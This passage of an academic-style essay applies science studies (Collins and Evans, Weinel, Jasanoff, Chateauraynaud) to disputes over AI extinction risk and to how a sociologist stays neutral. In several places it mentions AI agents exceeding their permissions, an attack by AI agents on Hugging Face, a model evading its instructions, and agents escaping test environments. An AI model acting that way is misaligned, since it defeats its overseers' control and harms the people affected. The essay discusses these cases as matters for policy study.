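The fact that AI has never caused human extinction does not by itself rule out expertise on that risk. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, and some fields work on events that have never happened. Engineers estimate the chance of a kind of reactor accident no one has seen by combining the measured failure rates of pumps and valves. Charney's committee in 1979 had never seen the carbon dioxide in the air double, but its members were experts on the parts of the problem and had physical equations for putting the parts together.

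By that standard, some people have contributory expertise on parts of the extinction claim. They can run experiments on its early steps, but nobody can yet do that for the later ones or combine the steps in a tested way. So a person can be an expert on several steps of the argument without being an expert on its conclusion. Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction falls outside the area where his experience gives him special authority, and so does LeCun's confidence that the danger is negligible.

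Some people have made the whole question their specialism, and they know its literature well enough to tell within minutes whether a newcomer knows it too. Collins and Evans are wary of this sort of skill. Their example is astrology, where drawing up a chart takes real training that an outsider couldn't fake but doesn't qualify anyone to advise a government. To explain why it doesn't, Collins and Evans need to say which fields count, and they admit that they have "almost nothing to say" about that. Their rough test is whether a field's skills are continuous with those of the scientists already working on the question.

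Alignment researchers who run experiments pass the test easily, because they use the methods of machine learning. Someone whose work is estimating the probability of doom is harder to place. A doubter would compare them to an astrologer, while a supporter would compare them to a reactor engineer. The third wave can't settle which comparison is right, although the question is close to the centre of the dispute over extinction, where many doubters think there is no subject to be an expert on.

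### What kind of science it is

Collins and Evans also sort sciences by how soon specialists can be expected to agree. In normal science, they already agree. In what Collins and Evans call Golem science, after the clumsy creature of Jewish legend, specialists haven't agreed yet but probably will, as with the question of whether a certain genetically modified potato damages rats' stomachs. Historical sciences study a single course of events that nobody can rerun, such as long-term weather. Some are also reflexive, because people's responses to a forecast change the outcome.

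Collins and Evans use global warming as their example of a reflexive historical science, but their scheme needs to be applied carefully, because calling a whole subject "historical" hides the parts of it that specialists have settled. They wrote in 2002 that nobody should expect scientists to resolve questions in such sciences in the foreseeable future. That is reasonable about the climate of 2100, which depends on how much coal people burn. It was wrong about whether people were warming the planet, since Oreskes found two years later that no paper in her sample disputed that they were. A lobbyist could have quoted the passage alongside the Luntz memo.

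The claim about AI agents looks like Golem science. If the companies let them see the records, specialists could count how often agents exceed their permissions and settle the question. The extinction claim is reflexive, because a warning that works prevents the event. If governments restrict AI and humanity survives, both sides will say this proves them right.

Collins and Evans conclude that in reflexive cases, experts on politics, regulation and society should take part in the technical discussion as experts, not only as citizens with opinions. For AI, this would mean that a panel estimating the danger should include people who know how arms treaties hold up or how regulators lose their independence. This conclusion supports Bareis and colleagues' complaint that most of the papers they read ignored the politics AI depends on.

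### Advice and decision

The third wave divides a decision into two phases. In the technical phase, experts answer questions such as whether an AI agent can escape its test environment. In the political phase, citizens and their representatives decide what they want. Politics also influences the technical phase, because scientists are people. But Collins and Evans say nobody should try to increase that influence, just as showing that judges are sometimes biased doesn't justify making them more biased.

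They add that an opinion survey or a vote can represent people in the political phase, but a technical contribution has to come from someone who can respond as the work develops. That casts some doubt on how people use the surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction comes from a poll, and most of the researchers who answered it have probably never worked on the question. The poll is useful evidence of what the profession believes, but it doesn't replace the work of the few dozen people who might find out whether a particular step in the argument holds.

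*The politics and policy of the Third Wave* (Collins, Weinel and Evans, 2010) advises governments to ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, and publicise the answers, before making a decision, which is always political. Collins and Evans took this advice further in their 2017 book *Why Democracies Need Science*. Under the book's proposal, as described in *Expertise in Political Contexts* (Caudill, 2020), a law professor's account of the third wave, politicians may reject expert advice as long as they do so openly and do not disguise or distort what the experts agree on to make the decision easier.

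Under this rule, the invented official could refuse to pay for safety tests on the grounds that the danger is uncertain and the hospitals need the money. Voters could then judge his priorities. He couldn't write that the experts have no case because rich donors support them, since that would justify a spending decision by misreporting the state of knowledge.

Caudill finds a gap in the scheme. The book says that scientists settle their disputes by observation and theory, without arguing about consequences. But scientists also disagree about how much evidence of a danger a government needs before it acts, and no observation can settle that. Much of the AI dispute is of this kind. The philosopher Huw Price's answer in *Big bang, low bar* is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Blake Richards and colleagues, who compare AI extinction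 to an asteroid strike, seem to accept some version of this rule but disagree about the numbers. When researchers say that the evidence does or doesn't justify new laws, they are speaking in the political phase, where their votes count the same as anyone else's.

The 2017 book also proposes a body to tell governments how strong the scientific consensus on a question is. Asking the leading scientists isn't enough because, in words that Caudill quotes, "they believe in their work and champion it fiercely." Since agreement among scientists is a social fact, the book proposes that social scientists help establish it and that consensus be reported in grades. The International AI Safety Report already does some of this work for AI, but Bengio, who leads it, is a party to the disagreement, however fairly his team reports it. The proposed body might report near-unanimity that AI agents sometimes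 break their rules and no consensus about extinction. Contributing to it would give STS scholars a useful role that involves neither attacking nor endorsing the experts.

### Weinel's test for counterfeit controversies

A report that experts disagree can mislead a government if somebody has staged the disagreement. Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, looks for a way to tell. He imagines waking up one morning convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer, and telling the newspapers. People who eat a lot of kiwis and have cancer come forward, campaigners demand a ban, and cancer specialists deny the link. There is now a public controversy, and he thinks ministers should ignore it. A genuine scientific controversy, he argues, has to meet four conditions:

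1. The claim fits with existing science as far as it can, even if it would overturn part of it.
2. The person who started the controversy has relevant expertise, certified or not.
3. Someone has done work to support the claim, such as an experiment, a published theory or systematic observation.
4. Specialists are still arguing about it, and haven't already rejected it or stopped paying attention.

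A claim that fails any one of these criteria is counterfeit. Weinel adds that a counterfeit claim may still turn out to be true. His test is only for deciding what governments should ignore for now, and scientists remain free to investigate such claims.

His main case is South Africa. A trial published in 1994 showed that the drug AZT cut the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby by about two thirds, and a later trial in Bangkok found that a shorter course cut it by about half. In late 1998 the government shelved plans to provide the drug, saying the money would do more good in education and prevention. In October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki gave a different reason. He told parliament's second chamber that a large scientific literature described the drug as dangerously toxic, and urged members to read it on the internet.

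Weinel asks how Mbeki came to know this. He had no training in pharmacology. The manuscript that first interested him was by a lawyer who had collected quotations about the drug's risks and left out its benefits. He briefly consulted scientists at a South African medical university and stayed in touch only with those who agreed with him. He couldn't tell from reading papers which ones specialists took seriously, because specialists share that knowledge mostly by talking to one another. The controversy therefore fails the second condition.

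The government refused to supply the drug until courts forced it to. Weinel calculates that with 70,000 babies infected each year, a national programme that halved the risk could have saved 105,000 babies over three years. That assumes the programme would have reached almost every mother from the start, which no health service manages, and in his text he claims only tens of thousands. He also points out that his test didn't apply to the 1998 argument about money, and wouldn't have applied if Mbeki had said he didn't want to depend on foreign drug companies. Those were political reasons that voters could have debated.

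The other cases fail later in the list. Andrew Wakefield, the doctor who told a press conference in 1998 that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might cause autism, had enough expertise. But his own paper said, "We did not prove an association", so he had no work to support the claim. The physicist Joseph Weber had expertise and publications when he lobbied Congress in 1992 against a new detector for gravitational waves, saying that his cheaper ones were good enough. His colleagues had already rejected that argument at conferences in the 1980s but mostly hadn't bothered to say so in print, so an outsider who read only the journals would have thought the question was still in dispute.

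All of these disputes were over when Weinel wrote about them, though he thought his conditions would also work on ongoing disputes. Applying them to AI is therefore an inference from his work.

The dispute over extinction seems to pass Weinel's test. Both sides use ordinary computer science, and both include leading researchers. The supporting work is thin, but it includes experiments on unintended goals, and a published theory would be enough for Weinel. Specialists have also been arguing openly for about a decade. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled his colleagues to show that they didn't share Bostrom's fears. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* answers him by arguing that Bostrom's book was influential because it explained the danger, not because of its surveys. The dispute over mass death passes for the same reasons. Governments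 should therefore take both disputes seriously, but the test doesn't show which side is right, and Weinel says he never meant it to.

Whether a controversy over the claim about agents is genuine depends on what someone denies. A lobbyist who said today that agents never exceed their permissions would be starting a counterfeit controversy, since no specialist still argues that. A dispute about how often they do it, or how much harm it causes, is genuine. This test would separate denial from scepticism more fairly than Yampolskiy's definition does, because it doesn't assume that the doubters are mistaken. Most academic doubters would count as sceptics under it.

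The second condition, which concerns the person who started the controversy, is hard to apply to AI because the answer depends on how far back one looks. If the dispute began with Bostrom or MIRI, it arguably began without contributory expertise in machine learning, but if it began with Turing or Wiener, it began with one of the best-qualified people alive at the time. A claim's first advocate doesn't seem to matter much once qualified people have examined it and taken it up, and rejecting the claim because of who first made it would be a form of the debunking inference. In the later version that Caudill summarises, Weinel asks for expertise from people who challenge a consensus. That wording is better, but it hardly applies where there is no consensus to challenge.

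The test's result can also change over time. In 2012, before Bostrom's book, most AI researchers paid no attention to the idea of extinction, which Weinel counts as rejection. A minister applying his conditions would have ignored the warnings then, but not ten years later. Weinel allows for this, since a new argument among specialists reopens a question. But specialists' silence is better evidence against a claim when they have examined and rejected it, as they had with Weber's detectors, than when they have never examined it. An official can only find out which is the case by asking the specialists.

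### Objections to the third wave

*Social Studies of Science*, which had published the 2002 paper, printed replies the following year from Sheila Jasanoff, Brian Wynne and Arie Rip. Jasanoff objected that the public takes part in technical decisions to challenge the questions officials put to experts, which may be the wrong ones, and to hold the experts to account, as well as to add expertise. Wynne thought that Collins and Evans had reduced public issues to factual propositions, as though people only wanted to know whether a technology was safe. Rip doubted that an analyst could sort the experts in advance, because people partly work out which expertise is relevant while they deal with the problem.

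Collins and Evans replied that they did not want to keep the public from framing the questions, but that a question, once asked, still needs an answer from people able to give one. Their 2002 paper supports this reply, since it says that experts may not have been given questions that match what the public cares about. But it makes the point only in passing, and most of its framework applies only after somebody has chosen the question.

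For AI, the choice of question affects which experts a government consults. If it asks how likely AI is to cause extinction, it will consult machine-learning researchers. If it asks who should control AI systems and who will lose their jobs to them, it will consult trade unions, economists and groups like DAIR. Critical scholars who complain that attention to extinction crowds out present harms are making Jasanoff's objection. It is a good argument for asking both questions, but it doesn't help answer the first, and a minister who wants to know whether an agent can escape from its test environment still needs an answer.

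In later work, Collins and his colleagues base their case for science less on what scientists know and more on how they behave. In *The Third Wave and populism*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2023) describe science as "craftwork with integrity" and argue that it can act as a check on populist leaders because scientists are supposed to report honestly and expose their work to criticism. By that standard, governments have less reason to defer to the AI companies. A company's researchers may be honest, but if they can't publish their records, nobody outside can criticise their work. Safety researchers whose donors are already worried about AI have a milder problem meeting the same standard, though they usually do publish.

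Collins, Evans and Luis Reyes-Galindo proposed "virtual diversity", in which scientists, or intermediaries who understand both sides, learn a community's experience well enough to bring it into a technical debate. *Virtual diversity revisited* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2025) replies to four scholars who criticised the idea. One dispute concerns Flint, Michigan, where the engineer Marc Edwards showed that corrosive river water was drawing lead out of the pipes, and the city changed its supply. According to the reply, the critic Shobita Parthasarathy thinks that Edwards fits the trio's idea of an intermediary and still failed, because his focus on lead kept him from appreciating other problems, such as Legionnaires' disease. Collins and colleagues answer that he solved one problem and that a better intermediary would have dealt with the rest.

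They agree about what happened in Flint but disagree about how much to expect of one specialist. An alignment researcher who listened to the public's fears about AI might do what Edwards did and find the part he could measure. He would probably mistake a worry about machines taking decisions away from people for a worry about machines with the wrong goals, and overlook people who would object even if the goals were right.

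The bitterest passage concerns the MMR vaccine. Collins and colleagues write that Jasanoff, Wynne and others in STS supported parents who believed that the vaccine had caused their children's autism, and have never withdrawn that support, even after outbreaks of measles. Part of their evidence for this serious charge is their own recollection of a conference in Tokyo and notes that Evans took at a workshop in 2008. According to the notes, Wynne and Jerome Ravetz said that officials were unreasonably dismissing the parents' "relevant questions". But someone can think that the parents' questions deserved a proper answer and still think that the vaccine doesn't cause autism. Collins and colleagues also quote a talk in which Jasanoff said that expert institutions exercise authority that is "political in the very same way that our elected bodies are political". That is a claim about authority,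 not about the vaccine's effects. They offer no evidence that STS led any parent to refuse the vaccine, just as Latour offered none that it contributed to climate denial.

They are more convincing about why the parents' evidence could not settle whether the vaccine causes autism. Many children show the first signs of autism at about the age when they get the vaccine, so some parents will see the signs appear soon after it by chance. Epidemiologists could answer the parents because they had figures for whole countries, and autism had not become more common where doctors used the vaccine. Outsiders have no comparable figures for AI agents, so they can't yet say how unusual the attack on Hugging Face was.

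## How to study a warning one neither accepts nor rejects

Nobody has data that would settle whether AI could cause mass death or extinction, so a sociologist who studies the people giving these warnings may finish her fieldwork undecided. Her colleagues would probably call her an agnostic, but people use that word for several positions, some much easier to defend than others.

### What agnosticism is

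Agnosticism about a claim means neither accepting nor rejecting it. Someone who accepts a claim relies on it when she makes plans, and someone who rejects it leaves it out. An agnostic about human extinction from AI treats it as an open possibility and can say what sort of evidence would persuade her either way.

Methodological relativism, or suspending judgement as a method, governs only how a sociologist explains beliefs. She could follow it while privately certain that AI will kill everyone. Readers who don't know this are likely to mistake the silence the method requires for private doubt.

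Some people who call themselves agnostic actually put the probability near zero. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a billion has rejected the claim. They may say that nobody can know, yet plan as though the chance were zero. One way to find out whether they are undecided is to ask how much they would pay for better evidence. If they would pay nothing, however cheap and informative the test, they have made up their mind.

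Being undecided about one claim is also no reason to be undecided about the others. After the attack on Hugging Face, a researcher has no good reason to be undecided about whether AI agents ever do harm by exceeding their permissions. She can still be undecided about how often they do, and about the risk of extinction.

### Supporting precautions while undecided

A precaution is worth paying for if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* the precaution's cost. The precaution is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

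Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme of safety tests costs $50 million and removes a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The tests are worth their cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.5 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is between 1 and 20 per cent can support them without deciding where in that range it falls. She would have much less reason to support a measure that removed the same share of the risk for $2 billion, because it would be worth its cost only if the chance were above 20 per cent. If her range started at 0.1 per cent, she wouldn't know whether even the $50 million tests were worth it. So someone who is undecided about a warning can still support precautions, but being undecided doesn't commit her to any particular one.

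The calculation works badly for extinction. If *L* is the value of everyone who might ever live, the calculation justifies almost any precaution at almost any probability, which is what Müller and Spielkamp objected to. It is more useful for disasters whose losses people can roughly estimate.

Officials can ask sensible questions about a warning without knowing its probability or deciding whether to accept it. Jasanoff's *Technologies of Humility* proposes that policymakers assess what is unknown or uncertain by looking at framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. For AI agents, this would presumably mean asking who defined the problem, who would get hurt, who gains and who loses, and how anyone would learn from a failure.

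### Neutrality, distance and engagement

It is harder to say what she should do as a researcher. In May 1996 *Social Studies of Science* devoted an issue to this question, prompted by the argument in "Captives of Controversy" that the less credible side tends to capture studies that treat both sides symmetrically.

*In Praise of Futile Gestures* (Collins, 1996) defended neutrality. Collins thought that calls for researchers to commit themselves were either badly reasoned or disguised pleas for the caller's favourite causes. He rejected the argument that every scientific claim contains a commitment, so a researcher may as well admit hers, and the argument that one side will capture her whatever she does. He also described a controversy study that people had received in a way nobody expected. A football referee also has preferences he can't get rid of, but he can still apply the same offside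 rule to both teams.

Collins's view of how researchers should explain beliefs can fairly be called strict neutrality, and he still defends the need for symmetry there in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism* (2014). The label doesn't cover everything he thinks, because the 1996 paper ends with good reasons for commitment, including that sociologists should practise what he calls "analytic critique of science".

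Brian Wynne made the best objection in the same issue. He complained that both Collins and his opponents assumed the sides of a dispute are already settled when a researcher starts studying it. Roberge's *Hail to the doomers*, a paper for a 2024 STS conference, shows why this matters for AI. It describes Bengio's warnings and LeCun's reply that talk of doom is "preposterous", then adds a lesser-known group, including Gebru and Bender, whose main concern is who controls AI. A researcher who was neutral between Bengio and LeCun would have left this group out. She can ask the participants what they think the dispute is about, but she still has to decide whom to include, and being neutral doesn't help her choose. Roberge doesn't claim to be neutral, since he calls the third group's perspective "sociologically accurate".

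The social theorist Dick Pels wanted a position between neutralists like Collins and politically committed scholars like Brian Martin, so he proposed replacing "symmetry" and "neutrality" with "distance" and "autonomy". On this view a researcher may have opinions, but she needs an institution that protects her from the people she studies. In a later chapter with the same title as his 1996 article, *The Politics of Symmetry*, Pels writes that the field had drifted towards a "value-free or 'a-critical' relativism".

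Martin replied that autonomy sounds good in principle but asked what it means in practice when armies, governments and companies pay for much research and most scientists are employees. He found Pels too abstract to answer that question. The complaint is fair, although Pels was right that autonomy is worth protecting.

Some scholars are more openly partisan. *Science Studies and Activism*, by Woodhouse, Hess, Martin and colleagues, discusses "thoughtful partisanship" as a possibility for the field. This suits someone who has already decided whether to believe the warnings. An agnostic could adopt a narrower version and campaign for companies to publish their test records without promoting any view about extinction.

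In her contribution to the 1996 issue, Jasanoff noted that many of her colleagues thought even a limited relativism about scientific knowledge stopped them from recommending anything. She thought they could make recommendations if they considered more carefully which sites they studied, how they explained things and how they expressed their values. In *No Funeral Bells*, she and Hilton Simmet argue that governments should have to explain who produced the facts they use, which concerns prompted those facts, and what chance people had to debate them, because such facts always reflect earlier choices about what matters. A researcher could ask the same questions about a company's reassuring test results as about an expert's warning.

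Jasanoff and Simmet's own history contains the best objection to asking where warnings come from. Expert agencies grew quickly during the New Deal, the American government's economic programme of the 1930s. Businesses worried about what the agencies knew and how they used it, and pressed for access. In 1946 Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which let people challenge the agencies in court. Interests of every kind then used it for decades to contest official facts. Jasanoff and Simmet think this arguably weakened the government's authority to establish facts at all. A politician could delay a safety law in a similar way, by demanding another account of where the warnings came from.

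Latour feared that his field had helped people deny good evidence, and he proposed a different remedy. He wanted scholars "to protect and to care" and to add reality to matters of fact instead of subtracting it. That is good advice about global warming, but a scholar can follow it only if she already knows which facts deserve protection. If she described the support for the extinction claim with the care Latour gave the space shuttle, readers might think that support is stronger than it is.

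Someone who starts from Latour can also end up rejecting the warnings. In *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, Venturini (2023) tries to work out what Latour would have said about systems like ChatGPT. He quotes a 1998 conversation in which Latour compared the fuss about thinking machines to a contest between a man with a shovel and an earth-moving machine. Latour said that nobody concludes the earth-moving machine is escaping human control, although it is far stronger than the man. Venturini argues that no technology breaks free of the people who maintain it, and concludes that the risks of AI come from the business of selling attention and not from an "improbable singularity", the moment when machines escape their makers.

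He has a point about dependence, which is a weak spot in the usual argument for extinction. But he takes it from a general theory about how all technologies work, so no fact about a particular AI system could change his mind. Dependence also doesn't prevent harm. OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout their attack on Hugging Face.

### The sociology of alerts

In France, Francis Chateauraynaud and Didier Torny developed an approach that begins with the warning itself. In *Alertes et lanceurs d'alerte*, Chateauraynaud (2020) describes how the approach got its vocabulary. In late 1995, while working on a project called "The Prophets of Doom", he met Henri Pézerat, a toxicologist who had campaigned against asbestos for years. Pézerat said the title jarred, since workers were already dying of cancers caused by a danger known since the start of the century.

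Chateauraynaud dropped the title and coined *lanceur d'alerte*, or "alarm raiser", for any person, group or institution that notices early signs of danger and calls on someone with the power to act, before it is too late. He meant something wider than "whistleblower", which usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing, though the French press came to treat his phrase as a translation of that word.

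Chateauraynaud and Torny published *Les Sombres précurseurs* ("the dark forerunners") in 1999, about asbestos, nuclear power and prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease. They follow a warning from the people who first raise it to the authorities who might respond, and study how people argue about it and test it along the way. In *Mobilising around a risk*, Chateauraynaud and Torny (2005) avoid the usual contrast between "real" and "perceived" risk. They ask who raises an alarm and to whom, what evidence it gives others to check, and how much time it leaves to act. They compare cases by how far people could foresee the harm, whether anyone intended it and whether anyone can reverse it. A company can recall contaminated food, but nobody can remove asbestos fibres from a worker's lungs. They also say that every announcement of danger should get the same attention, with no ranking by importance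 in advance.

Chateauraynaud doesn't require people who raise an alarm to prove it. Demanding proof would silence them while the evidence is incomplete, which is when a warning is most useful. He requires proof only for accusations against particular people. He counts a false alarm as a success because it tests the arrangements for responding.

Isambert's (2002) review, *Francis Chateauraynaud, Didier Torny, Les Sombres précurseurs*, explains how the book separates an alarm from a prophecy of doom. The prophet believes that a process nobody can stop has already ruled out every other outcome. This distinction fits AI warnings well. By this test, someone who says that extinction is now certain is prophesying. MIRI is raising an alarm, since it wants governments to build an "off switch", however confident it is about what will happen without one.

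Isambert also describes a committee formed in 1989 to oppose the nuclear power station at Nogent-sur-Seine, upstream of Paris. Its members looked for the best scientific information and tried to involve everyone concerned, but they split into hardliners and moderates, then fell out with the people informing them. They wanted certainty, and when nobody could give it to them, they assumed the worst. The station had had no notable accident, so the hardliners' fears became theoretical and cosmic. People who can't get an AI company to prove that its systems are safe may be tempted to reason the same way.

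Nobody has enough attention to give every warning an equal share. A researcher can choose to take every warning seriously, but a ministry has to sort them. Chateauraynaud and Torny list the growing number of warnings among the difficulties everyone faces. They also give a reason to distrust any fixed order of importance. Before September 2001, officials treated the risk of an airliner hitting a nuclear plant as negligible, and afterwards they took emergency measures against it. That is a reason to reexamine neglected warnings from time to time, which a ministry could manage.

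Another weakness is that "alarm raiser" has become a compliment in French, just as "doomer" has become an insult in English. Calling Hinton an alarm raiser suggests that he has seen something. "People who warn" is duller but neutral. Chateauraynaud also says little in his opening chapters about the harm false alarms do, though an unnecessary ban or evacuation can do a lot.

### A quarter of a conference

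The field's largest society, the Society for Social Studies of Science, met in Seattle in 2025. In *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, Nafus (2026) counted 1,389 presentations, roundtables and practical sessions on the programme, of which 329 (24 per cent), including her own talk, were plainly about AI. She calls the count conservative because she judged mainly by titles and left out talks on data in general, social media and robotics.

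Nafus is an anthropologist who until recently led a research group in an AI laboratory at Intel. She objects to how much attention AI gets, not to how her colleagues study it, and says that plenty of the papers avoided criti-hype. Funders, universities and the press have decided that AI matters, and many scholars can't afford to refuse money set aside for it, so other subjects go unstudied. She compares the field to a plant whose roots have filled the pot and started to strangle the plant. The anthropologist Annemarie Mol had to show readers why a study of hardened arteries should interest them, and Nafus thinks this made the work better. She suggests that scholars ask of any subject, "does this need my analysis or my advocacy?"

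Her count can't show how the field treats warnings of catastrophe, because it combines every kind of AI research. The themes she remembers from Seattle are surveillance, Californian ideology, AI in the sciences, automation, and the materials that AI infrastructure consumes, but not extinction. A field can spend a quarter of its conference on AI and still have very few people studying both the warnings and the reassurances. Her objection is strongest against another paper on a subject that already has hundreds, and weaker against a symmetrical study of AI risk experts, which nobody seems to have done.

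Galanos's 2024 lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, traced how different groups, from believers in the singularity to people worried about jobs, compete to define the danger. Galanos thinks Hinton's decision to embrace the label "AI", which neural network researchers had once avoided, helped make their approach synonymous with the field. Galanos also proposed looking for people whom the dispute has pushed aside, as a way to avoid "political quietism", the habit of describing a dispute and leaving everything as it was. That brings more people into the dispute, but it doesn't help a scholar respond when someone with power uses her work.

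### A journalist, a senator and a company

In *Politicizing science*, Brown (2015) identifies five ideas of politics in STS and argues that no single standard can rank them because they serve different purposes, including criticism, description and democracy. The same may be true of these five approaches to a warning. Suppose the invented sociologist has published her study of AI risk experts, and three people contact her.

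A journalist might ask a researcher who studies AI experts whether the risk is real. If she is strictly neutral, she can truthfully say that she didn't study that, but the article may then report that an expert on AI experts declined to back them. Collins's rule allows her to say more, because it applies to her explanations, not her interviews. Pels's distance also allows her to answer, but it doesn't help her decide what to say. In Jasanoff's approach, she would describe who has answered the question so far and what outsiders were able to check. The journalist could reasonably ask again, because this wouldn't establish whether the risk is real.

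Latour and the French sociologists are more helpful here, because both would have her describe what supports each warning. For the claim about AI agents, she can point to OpenAI's admission and the investigators' reports. For extinction, she would find little evidence beyond the early experiments. So she might say: "AI agents have already done damage by breaking their rules. Specialists disagree about whether that could end in mass death or extinction, and my study doesn't settle it." If she privately thinks extinction is close to impossible, she should tell the journalist so, and say that this view didn't come from her study, rather than claim to be undecided.

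Then a senator quotes the researcher's account of the donors in a speech against a law requiring safety tests. Collins separates a method from its effects, so he could tell her that the speech doesn't make her study any worse. That is true, but the senator's audience is still misinformed. She can write to the committee that her findings about donors don't show whether AI agents are safe. This doesn't make her a partisan, as long as she would also correct a supporter of the law who claimed that she had vindicated the experts.

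Some uses of her findings that she dislikes may be accurate. If the law reserved seats on a safety board for groups that all depended on one foundation, her findings would be a good reason to amend the law, and she would have nothing to correct.

Chateauraynaud's rule about proof only partly helps her. If the senator says the experts must prove the danger before anyone investigates, he puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. But a law imposes costs on companies that may have done nothing wrong, and it is reasonable to ask its supporters for more than a warning. For the law as a whole, she would do better to use Jasanoff's questions and ask the senator to account for the companies' reassurances too. If he refuses, he is using the demand for accountability to delay.

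Finally, an AI company offers to pay for her next study. Collins could say that money doesn't change the method. It may not change the answers the researcher gets, but Nafus's experience at Intel suggests that it affects the questions she asks. In Nafus's laboratory, by definition, an issue was worth researching only if it involved machine learning. Nafus writes that working closely with the technology gave her a particular way of seeing the world, even while she tried to resist its worst tendencies.

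Pels is the most useful guide here because the offer threatens the researcher's autonomy. But refusing the money doesn't make her autonomous if she then takes funding from a foundation that is already worried about AI or a government that wants an AI industry. The terms of the grant matter more than its source. She should turn the company down if it will fund only research on people who warn about AI, because even if she reported nothing false, the company would have paid for a one-sided picture. She could accept if the grant also covered research on the company's own reassurances, gave her access to the records behind them, and left the company no say over publication. She would publish the contract with the study. Few companies would agree to these terms, and she could report that too.

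### Caveats and corrections

She would have had an easier time in all these cases if her study had applied the same rule to people who reassure the public as to people who warn it. She could have told the journalist why specialists disagree. The senator would have found an account of his own allies' funding a few pages after the account he quoted. The reason for applying the rule to both groups is the same as in the case of the official, whose estimate fell to 1 per cent because nobody had studied the doubters. Applying it means asking a company's head of policy the questions she asks an AI safety researcher: when he came to his view, who paid him at the time, and what would change his mind.

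The sociologist should also state what her findings don't imply about the truth of the warnings. In *The Sociology of Science for Non-Sociologists*, Collins gives the example of a fatal shooting. The immediate cause of the death is the shot, a more distant cause is the way guns are distributed in the country, and both can be part of the explanation. Similarly, a researcher may fear AI because she saw a model evade its instructions, and she may have been there to see it because a donor paid for the laboratory. A sociologist who studies the donor has found a distant cause. Her report should say whether she also looked for immediate causes and what she found.

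A general disclaimer like "this study takes no position on AI risk" protects the scholar but leaves readers free to conclude that the warnings are unfounded because of their social origins. It would be better to write something like: "Eleven of the twenty researchers we interviewed were already worried before they received a grant. We did not assess whether their reasons were good." A senator quoting the study could still leave that out, but a journalist who checked the quotation would find it.

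One could reply that people ignore caveats. Even specialists misread careful work. Collins, Wynne and Jasanoff all study how scientific claims spread, yet Martin lists them among those who, in the 1996 issue, read "Captives of Controversy" as advice to join the weaker side, or something like it. When Martin wrote an article to correct this reading, the newsletter mistakenly printed an earlier draft without the footnotes.

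This is a good reason not to expect much from caveats, but they are mainly for people who want to answer someone determined to misuse a study, such as the senator's opponent, a reporter, or a colleague of the invented official who reads his memo and looks up the source. Public corrections work the same way. If she publishes hers where the misuse appeared, the next person who searches for the quotation may find both the quotation and the correction.

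Critical scholars also worry that caveats blunt criticism. Nafus describes a "muddled middle" of research that tries to be both politically useful and intellectually ambitious and manages neither. Pages of hedging would push a study towards that middle, but a precise caveat needn't. Suppose the sociologist finds that an AI company wrote the definition of "dangerous" that a law later used. She can add that this doesn't show whether the company's systems are dangerous without weakening her finding, which is about who wrote the definition. The caveat weakens only criticism that relied on readers to conclude that the danger was invented, a conclusion her evidence never supported.

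The proposed experiment on experts' funders could also test whether caveats change what readers conclude, by adding just one group. That group would read the account of who pays the researchers, plus two sentences about what the account doesn't show. If these readers were as likely as the others to oppose paying for an investigation, scholars would have to rely on examining both sides and on corrections.
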